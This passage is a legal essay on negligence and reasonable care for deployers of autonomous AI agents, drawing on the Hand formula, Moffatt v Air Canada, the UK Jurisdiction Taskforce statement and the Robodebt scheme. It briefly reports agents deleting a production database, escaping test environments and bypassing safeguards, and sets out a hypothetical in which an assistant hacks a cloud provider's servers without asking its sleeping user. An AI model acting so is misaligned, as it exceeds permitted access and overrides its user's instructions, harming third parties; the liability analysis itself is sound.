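# What reasonable care requires of organizations that deploy autonomous software agents

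## What the law means by reasonable care

Reasonable care is the level of precaution that the law expects of a sensible person or organization in the defendant's position. Lawyers call this the standard of care, and conduct that falls below it a breach. Courts developed the idea in disputes over ships, roads, factories and hospitals. They now have to apply it to organizations that let software act without a person approving each step, such as brokers whose programs place trades, government departments whose systems send out debt notices, and companies whose AI assistants answer customers or change live databases.

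Courts have decided few cases about AI so far, and most of the detail on what judges, regulators and public inquiries regard as careless still comes from older failures of automated systems. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers based on shortfalls reported by Horizon, its faulty accounting system. In Australia, the government's Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to claim welfare debts that many people did not owe. At least one trading firm has lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour because of faulty software.

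An agent is software that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Many current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. There is no settled, exact definition of an agent, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that draws on a working group of more than twenty lawyers. The paper identifies three features that matter for liability. An agent works with little or no human intervention between instruction and outcome, plans how to reach the goal, and acts through tools such as database commands, whereas a text generator only produces words for a person to act on. "Automated system" is a wider term that covers agents and older rule-based software, such as Robodebt's, that acts or decides without case-by-case human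 approval. The deployer is the organization that uses an automated system for its own purposes, as distinct from the developer or supplier. An airline with a chatbot on its website is a deployer even if another company built the chatbot.

### The elements of negligence

When an automated system harms someone who has a contract with the deployer, the contract often determines who pays. In common law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case on the English model, people otherwise usually seek compensation by suing for negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm through carelessness.

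A claimant has to prove four things. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. The defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person in its position would have done. The breach caused the harm, which usually means the harm would not have happened without it. The harm was of a kind a reasonable person would have anticipated; lawyers say it was not too remote. If any of these is missing, the claim fails, so a company that runs an agent recklessly but by luck harms nobody has not committed negligence.

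*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) shows how the elements apply to real facts and contains the best-known attempt to say how much care is enough. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, was dealing with the loss of the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug had adjusted her mooring lines while moving other barges. The lines gave way, and she drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her near the bottom. Her owner, the Conners Company, employed a bargee to look after her, but he had left the previous afternoon and been gone for twenty-one hours. The court had to decide whether the owner had also been careless and should therefore bear part of the loss.

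Judge Learned Hand found that the bargee's absence had caused the barge to sink but not to break loose. The tug's men would have ignored any protest from him, so his presence would not have kept the barge from breaking loose. But he would have found the leak and called for help, and the tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The absence could therefore count against the owner only for the sinking, and the owner bore a third of that part of the loss.

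Whether the absence was careless in the first place depended, Hand wrote, on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, discounted by the chance of that harm. This is the Hand formula. Hand put no numbers into it and offered the algebra only as a way of bringing the idea "into relief". What he did with it was to ask how each quantity changed with the circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbor raises P. On the other side of the scale, a bargee has a life to lead, and the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Hand's actual ruling was narrow: in a busy wartime harbor, with barges constantly on the move, the owner should have had someone aboard during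 the working hours of daylight, unless the man had an excuse for being away.

The same reasoning applies to software. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send and an agent that moves money may run on the same model, but the one that moves money can do far more damage before anyone notices. Reasonable care may therefore plainly require precautions for that agent that would be too burdensome for the email drafter.

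### Custom and professional opinion

A deployer will often defend itself by saying it did what everyone else in the industry did. Hand had dealt with that defence fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, the crews would have heard the weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, so the owner had not departed from general practice.

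The tug company lost anyway. Hand accepted that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but he added that a whole trade might have been too slow to adopt new devices. Writing for the Second Circuit, he said that courts had the last word on what was required, and that some precautions were so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". His reasons for counting radios among them closely resemble the later formula, expressed in words. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave great protection to the barges in tow.

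Following custom still counts in a defendant's favour. What most firms do is good evidence of what is practicable and of which dangers people in the trade know about. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand himself left open that harbor custom might settle whether a bargee had to be aboard at night. Custom can be weaker evidence when a technology is only a few years old, because common practice may be no more than what the first users happened to do. In *Negligence & AI*, Och predicted that American courts will probably piece together a standard from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and companies' own policies. Defendants can argue that no settled standard existed at the time, and claimants can answer by holding a company to the promises in its own AI policy.

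English law protects professionals more. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case about hospital treatment, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis. In its commentary on clinical negligence, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects Bolam and *Bolitho* together to remain central when clinicians use AI. An English judge can find a whole profession careless, as Hand said a court could in *The T. J. Hooper*, but only after finding that the profession's reasoning does not hold up.

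Few organizations that deploy agents can currently rely on the Bolam test. It protects professional judgement, so a retailer or a logistics firm would face the ordinary question of what a reasonable company would have done. Even a law firm or a hospital would need the support of a responsible body of professional opinion, and opinion on how to run agents is only starting to form. Some professional bodies have begun to issue guidance. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) mentions guidance from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors and predicts that it will frame how courts assess surveyors' use of AI.

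### Regulators and public inquiries

Regulators use similar words for tests that do not depend on an injured customer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers with direct access to a market to keep risk controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. British financial regulators can penalize a senior manager whose part of a firm has broken the rules if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A broker with no working limit on the size of its orders can be in breach even when every order is correct, and a regulator that discovers the gap can act before anyone suffers a loss. In negligence, the same gap has no legal consequence until it causes somebody a loss.

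The two kinds of standard influence each other. Clyde & Co noted that courts will consider regulatory guidelines when assessing what a reasonable professional should have done, and Och expected American defendants to offer compliance with sector rules as proof of reasonableness. Such compliance is evidence of reasonable care, as compliance with custom is, but a court may still find that the rules required too little.

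A public inquiry does not impose liability. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, which governs the Horizon inquiry, the panel has no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. The royal commission on Robodebt could likewise make findings of fact, criticize individuals and refer them to other bodies, but it could not order anyone to pay. Inquiries are still some of the best sources on how automated systems go wrong inside organizations, because they can read years of internal correspondence that a single claimant would struggle to obtain. But their criticisms do not by themselves establish legal liability, because an inquiry can call conduct inexcusable without anyone having to show that a duty existed or that a particular omission caused a particular person's loss.

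### A chatbot that gave the wrong answer

The decision that lawyers cite most often on a deployer's responsibility for its software arose from a dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. After Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within days. Air Canada did not grant it, although a representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

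In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence in which someone carelessly makes an untrue or misleading statement and the claimant reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the chatbot was part of that website.

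On breach, Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The correct information on the other page did not help the airline, because it had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. He ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision has very little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its rulings bind no court; Business Law Today noted that *Moffatt* "is not a court decision". Rivers decided it on written submissions from a traveller without a lawyer and an airline employee. Moffatt had not used the words "negligent misrepresentation". The airline did not produce the contract terms it relied on or tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* observed that the decision leaves unclear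 whether the chatbot used AI.

Rivers had a wrong answer in front of him and no explanation of how it came about, which Lerners, a Canadian law firm, thought made the finding of breach easy. A deployer with records of its testing and corrections would at least have had something to argue. *Moffatt* is therefore a poor guide to how much checking is enough, though it is more useful for predicting how a tribunal would treat a company's argument that its software is to blame instead.

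*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for summaries in its search results that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". Google had objected that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), this defence failed, as had Air Canada's similar suggestion that Moffatt should have read the other page.

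### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

English courts have had hardly any AI liability cases. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of senior lawyers, set out how it expected such cases to go. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. The group's Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), deals with unintended harm. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which easily covers agents. Whittaker pointed out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the statement leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. It would therefore not cover a British equivalent of Robodebt.

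The Taskforce starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so software cannot owe a duty or be sued. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for it. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself, but it requires a legal person to have committed the wrong. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much as it treats a company's human writers. On the Taskforce's reading, English negligence law does not go that far. If a careless clerk wipes a customer's records, the customer need only prove the clerk's carelessness, but if an AI agent wipes them, the customer generally has to prove that some person or organization was careless, such as the manager who chose the agent or the company that gave it access. There are exceptions, such as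 a hospital's duty to its patients, which the hospital cannot hand to anyone else.

The Taskforce expects ordinary negligence to cover the rest. In a passage that Mishcon de Reya quoted, it saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI failures, and in many cases no practical difficulty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists what the Taskforce thought likely to be a breach by a professional, including failing to investigate a new system before relying on it and failing to oversee what it produces.

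The Taskforce also thought that a professional could be careless by *not* using AI. One of its examples is a radiologist who, without a logical reason, does not use a system that is good at spotting cancerous tumours. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) highlights another, a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. A&O Shearman objected that where several tools can do a job properly, the professional should be free to choose, and suggested that liability would arise mainly where the tool could make a major difference to the outcome. With that qualification, the idea is not radical, since the radiologist is in roughly the same position as the tug owner without radios in 1932. But the argument depends on the tool being reliable at the task, and it does not justify a deployer removing supervision just because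 the software is usually right.

The Statement does not bind courts, and it disclaims being legal advice, as Mills & Reeve noted. But it will probably carry weight, because English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. There is some reason to discount its confidence, because the Taskforce exists to promote the use of English law, as 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* explains, and could be expected to find that English law works well. The Taskforce itself acknowledged possible "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision, the Law Gazette reported. Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) listed uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing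 protections.

### Foreseeing what an agent will do

People use agents because they do not want to specify every step. A deployer may therefore truthfully say that it did not foresee what the agent did. Whether that is a defence depends on what the law required the deployer to foresee.

Courts have usually required the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child might foreseeably get burned, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable. This test can be difficult to apply because a court can describe the type of harm broadly or narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten chemical, which erupted a minute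 or two later and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different type of harm, so the worker lost.

The same dispute over how to describe the harm can arise with agents. IMDA's paper mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. The risk is obvious if the harm is described as loss of data through an agent with permission to delete it, but perhaps nobody foresaw the particular steps that led to the deletion. The Taskforce seems to favour the broader description. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

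A more direct reply to a deployer who pleads surprise is that anyone who knows a system will sometimes act in unplanned ways has foreseen what matters, even without knowing which unplanned act will come next. The Taskforce compared AI with a child, whose acts do not usually break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm, even when the child acts deliberately. Hand reasoned similarly about the *Anna C*. He thought it enough that, with so many barges being moved in such haste, somebody might do the work badly, and he did not ask whether the barge's owner could have foreseen the particular tug, lines and tanker's propeller involved.

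This reply becomes stronger as incidents become public. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, records that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A deployer in 2027 will struggle to claim that nobody knew such things happened. As Och put it, "What was unforeseeable one year may be deemed foreseeable the next." A court should still judge each deployer by what people knew when it acted.

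The reply establishes only that some misbehaviour was foreseeable. The claimant must still show a breach by identifying a precaution that a reasonable deployer would have taken and that would have prevented the harm. Mandagere noted that the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the exact manner of failure difficult to predict. This is a strong defence against a complaint of inadequate testing, because nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has imagined. It is a weak defence if the complaint is that the agent had permissions it did not need, because withholding permission to delete, for example, prevents deletion however the agent fails. Some uses may allow no adequate precaution, and then the question, which Mandagere also lists, is whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

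If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, negligence gives the injured person nothing. IMDA's working group left this problem unresolved, as one of three questions for further study. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. The obvious alternative is strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence but would ease the claimant's burden. He proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would let a claimant get to a jury without further evidence of breach if an AI model had behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or had clearly defeated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The proposal concerns the companies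 that develop AI models, and no court has yet extended it to deployers, but it resembles what Rivers did when Air Canada offered no explanation for its chatbot.

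## Checking that the system may lawfully do the task

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The system did most of what its designers intended, but the law did not allow the government to calculate debts the way the system did. More testing would have exposed several faults in the software, but not this main problem. A deployer therefore needs to know whether it may lawfully do the task before it asks how accurately the system does it.

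### How Robodebt turned annual income into a debt

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and its officials devised the scheme. For years Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, a compliance officer could check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Each year officers reviewed the files that seemed most likely to reveal an overpayment, about 20,000 in all.

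Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes described the change in the overview of her July 2023 report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Under Robodebt, a letter told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed that the employer's figure was right, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. If the fortnightly average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. Human Services then demanded the money plus a 10 per cent penalty, and could deduct it from current benefits, send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

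The flaw is easiest to see with a simplified benefit rule. Suppose that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no income. She declares all this correctly and owes nothing. Her employer has reported A$26,000 for the year, which averaging spreads over 26 fortnights:

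26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The system now treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit, which is A$900 above the threshold. It calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × 900 = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. With the penalty, she receives a demand for A$6,435.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose a man on benefits all year earns A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and declares none of it. He owes A$650 under the same rule, but his average is A$100 a fortnight, which is at the threshold, so the system finds no debt. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

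The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Averaging earnings replaced this rule with one that Parliament had not enacted.

### The legal advice of 2014

Government officials knew about the legal problem before anyone built the system. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Human Services raised the idea with Social Services in October 2014. On 7 November a policy official at Social Services replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend such debts in a tribunal or court. On 18 December a departmental lawyer formally advised, in a single, more cautious sentence, that debts based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this on to Human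 Services before Christmas.

At Human Services, a policy officer had written a summary concluding that the legislation permitted averaging. A checklist attached to the December draft of the proposal recorded that someone had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft or the checklist. In January 2015, officials asked those lawyers whether they could require people to respond online, and whether the system could apply a result automatically if someone did not. They did not ask whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers' answer did not address it.

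Social Services sent its objections in writing on 20 January. The next day a Human Services official drafted a response and asked two colleagues in compliance to review it, adding, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One of them replied that she did not think there was.

The warning that the scheme would need new legislation still reached ministers, in a February minute. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. Holmes found that its drafters had avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely stating that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

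In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the submission was being prepared. It found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### Removing the compliance officers

Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real earnings. Robodebt applied it automatically unless the recipient supplied better information. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters.

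People could thus be given a debt just for not replying, even though they had many innocent reasons not to reply. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that former welfare recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to the department's figures in Holmes's report, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

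People who did reply had to do work that officers had previously done, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits.

From September 2016 Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, summarized the Royal Commission's message in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* as "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer with time to look at the example above would probably have noticed that the woman had lost her job. But human review would have helped only if the department had let officers reject the averaged figure.

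### Warnings after the launch

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body for welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically then. Instead, ministers defended it in public, and Social Services obtained a new internal legal opinion supporting averaging "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case law.

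The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, was then examining the scheme. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only the new opinion. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion too, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and it also classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

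The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that Robodebt's business rules accurately reflected the law, and for years ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was legal. Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, were cancelling debts because averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. Human Services corrected those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. Until mid-2018, it neither appealed the decisions nor referred them to Social Services, although its own arrangements required referral. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern.

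In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging tax-office income was not a permissible way to determine entitlement. The department never had the draft finalized and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, did not give an opinion until September 2019, after two recipients had brought cases in the Federal Court.

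### *Amato* and *Prygodicz*

In the first of those cases, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as nil in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. The second concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. The Canberra Times reported that the government conceded by letter about a week before the hearing. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019), the government accepted that it had acted unlawfully in raising the debt, adding the penalty and taking the refund.

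Justice Davies made the orders in November 2019 with both sides' consent. They included a declaration that averaged tax-office income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because nobody argued the point before the judge, *Amato* is a weaker precedent than a contested decision would have been. The declaration nevertheless matched the Solicitor-General's advice. That advice had left averaging open only where other evidence showed the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported.

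*Amato* concerned one person's debt, while the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) arose from a class action over the whole scheme. The settlement included declarations that some of the government's decisions were not validly made, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's summary of the judgment.

A judge asked to approve a settlement decides whether it is fair and reasonable for the people it binds, and does not try the underlying claims. The judge in *Prygodicz* therefore did not decide whether the government was negligent, or whether a department owes a duty of care to the people whose debts it calculates.

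The class had a strong claim in unjust enrichment, which allows people to recover money that someone else had no right to keep. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on this claim, and soon afterwards the government announced refunds. Such a claim does not require proof of carelessness, so a deployer that collects money without legal authority may have to return it even if it tested and supervised its software thoroughly.

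### What the Royal Commission recommended

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to stop legal advice from being lost again. The Commission recommended that every new proposal to Cabinet state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, include any legal advice on that question, and indicate whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with the advice. It also recommended that departments finalize draft advice within three months or record why they have not, and that Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise important legal issues.

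The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain in plain language on their websites how a system works and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

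The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission said the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to how departments respond to the Ombudsman. The Attorney-General's Department had also held a consultation on the automation framework, to which the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) responded. But an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that "nothing has changed" on the framework or the auditing body. It described newer assessment systems in which a reviewer who disagrees with a result can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If that description is right, the Commission's call for a clear path to review remains unmet in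 an important respect.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people who had supposedly obtained unemployment benefits dishonestly and accuse them of fraud.

In December 2014, for example, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 in repayments, penalties and interest. He protested through its website, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the agency's notices because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended.

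Australia's government had no authority for its method of calculating debts. Michigan could lawfully recover money from people who had committed fraud, but only if it followed certain procedures. For example, the claimants relied on a federal law that requires a state to give notice, allow 60 days to present evidence and consider that evidence before it collects such a debt from a federal tax refund. They alleged that MiDAS did not allow the 60 days or let the agency consider the evidence, and that its questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected them.

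In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for a violation of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. They could not do so if the constitution gave another branch of government the task of enforcing the right or if another branch had already provided an adequate remedy, but neither exception applied. The dissenting judges objected mainly that only the legislature could create such a claim.

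About 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). But the court had assumed that the allegations were true, as courts must at that stage. It did not find that MiDAS had denied anyone due process, and it sent the case back to the lower court. A 2019 ruling in the same case had helped people who never saw their notices, because it held that the time limit for suing ran from when the agency took their property.

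### What to settle before testing accuracy

A deployer first needs written legal advice that covers each step the system will take. Robodebt required authority to demand information, to calculate income by averaging, to add a penalty and to seize tax refunds. The penalty required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, but Holmes found no evidence that anyone had thought about these grounds. The lawyers should also see the rule exactly as the system will apply it. Human Services could usefully have asked, "If someone does not reply, may we treat averaged income as proof of a debt?" Its officials asked only about the first part, the failure to reply.

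The Hand formula is little help with this check. A department can use it to decide that an extra test is not worth the cost, but large expected savings do not give the department legal power to claim money.

Private companies have to look for their authority in contracts, licences and consumer law as well as legislation. Agents make this harder because they choose some of their own steps. For example, an agent told to recover overdue accounts might add late fees that the customers' contracts do not allow. Legal advice therefore needs to cover the actions the agent could take as well as the goal it is given.

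A deployer should next work through real cases by hand under the legal rule and compare the results with those of the rule it plans to automate. Cases with unusual features, such as a job that ended halfway through the year, are the most useful. Human Services had some evidence of this kind from an analysis in late 2014, which found that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That result should have prompted someone to ask why a change in arithmetic made people owe more. A difference of zero would not have shown that the method was safe, because debts that are too high and too low can cancel out in a total. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that an assistant director in the compliance branch had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing.

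The deployer also has to decide who must prove what, and what happens when a person does not respond. The software needs a default for that case, so if nobody chooses one openly, the programmers will choose it when they write the code. Under Robodebt, the default was to raise a debt, although the department could have asked the employer next, as it had the legal power to do. Asking people for information can be reasonable, especially about recent events they know more about than the deployer does. It becomes hard to defend when the records are years old and the deployer cannot show that its letter arrived.

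### Policy failure or software failure?

One objection is that this has little to do with software, because officials chose an unlawful policy and a government determined to save money could have carried it out with clerks and calculators. Nataliya Ilyushina, a research fellow at RMIT University in Melbourne, took a similar view in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, saying "it is not the machine that failed" and blaming people's poor judgement about what the machine could do.

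The objection is largely right about the cause. In 2015 Human Services ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on tax-office figures to raise a debt when people did not respond, and the law did not permit that either. The software also had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Fixing these faults would have made the system more reliable, but it would still have issued unlawful debts.

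But software made the policy practical on a scale officers could not have reached. Human Services had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and checking them all at the old rate of 20,000 a year would have taken more than four decades. Holmes thought the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Automation cut the cost of pursuing the rest, although the government had less to gain from them and recipients still faced the same demands for old payslips.

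Even if Robodebt was a policy failure, the deployer is still responsible, because it chose the policy and put it into the software. If anything, this strengthens the case for checking the law first, since a system can pass a technical review even when its underlying rule is unlawful. The Ombudsman's 2017 report criticized many technical problems but concluded that Robodebt raised accurate debts "based on the available information". In the example above, that information was an annual income of A$26,000, which the system correctly divided by 26.

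## Dividing responsibility between developers, suppliers and deployers

The Australian government devised and ran Robodebt itself, but companies that deploy agents today usually buy most of the technology from others. An injured person may therefore be able to sue several parties. A deployer needs to know which precautions it is legally required to take itself, and whether it can recover from its suppliers any compensation it has to pay.

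### Who controls what

The discussion paper that IMDA published in May 2026 describes the organizations and people involved in an agent's work. These are the main roles:

| Role | Part in the agent's work | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model that plans the agent's steps | Training data, safety tests, built-in safeguards, stated limits on use |
| Tool provider | Supplies the means of acting, such as software that operates a web browser | How the tool works, who may use it and how often |
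| System provider | Combines model and tools into a working agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features |
| Deployer | Uses the agent for its own business | Choice of task, access to data, permission to change or delete things, human review |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | Instructions, approvals, reliance on the results |
| Third party | Has no part in it, but may suffer harm | Very little |

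One organization can have several roles. A bank that builds its own agent on another company's model is both the system provider and the deployer, and has to take the precautions expected of each.

IMDA's working group thought responsibility should generally depend on who has the most control, who has the best access to information and who is closest to the end user. These are often different organizations. A model developer can change how the model behaves but cannot see what every customer will do with it, while a deployer knows the task but usually cannot retrain the model. Some members therefore thought developers should deal only with general risks, such as made-up answers and data leaks, and leave the dangers of a particular use to the deployer. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models, so they should build in strong safeguards and tell customers what risks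 remain.

### An invented case: the assistant that broke into a server

The working group applied these ideas to a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal-assistant agent that company Y sells to the public. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and lets the agent read it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

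Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the details, although Z has taken the security measures usual in its industry. Z loses money through further downtime. The agent also exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledged that it would normally consult Alice first, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

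The first difficulty for Z and its customers is showing that anyone owed them a duty of care. The working group generally agreed that each actor could foresee damage from its own carelessness. But Singapore law also requires proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship between claimant and defendant. The group doubted that Y was close enough to Z or the customers, since a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. The model developer and the tool provider are even further removed. One counterargument is that these companies intend their products for mass use and often have to fix security flaws after release. Some members also argued that the more an organization controls how an agent works, the more it should have potential victims in mind.

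If a duty existed, a court would ask which precautions each defendant could reasonably have taken:

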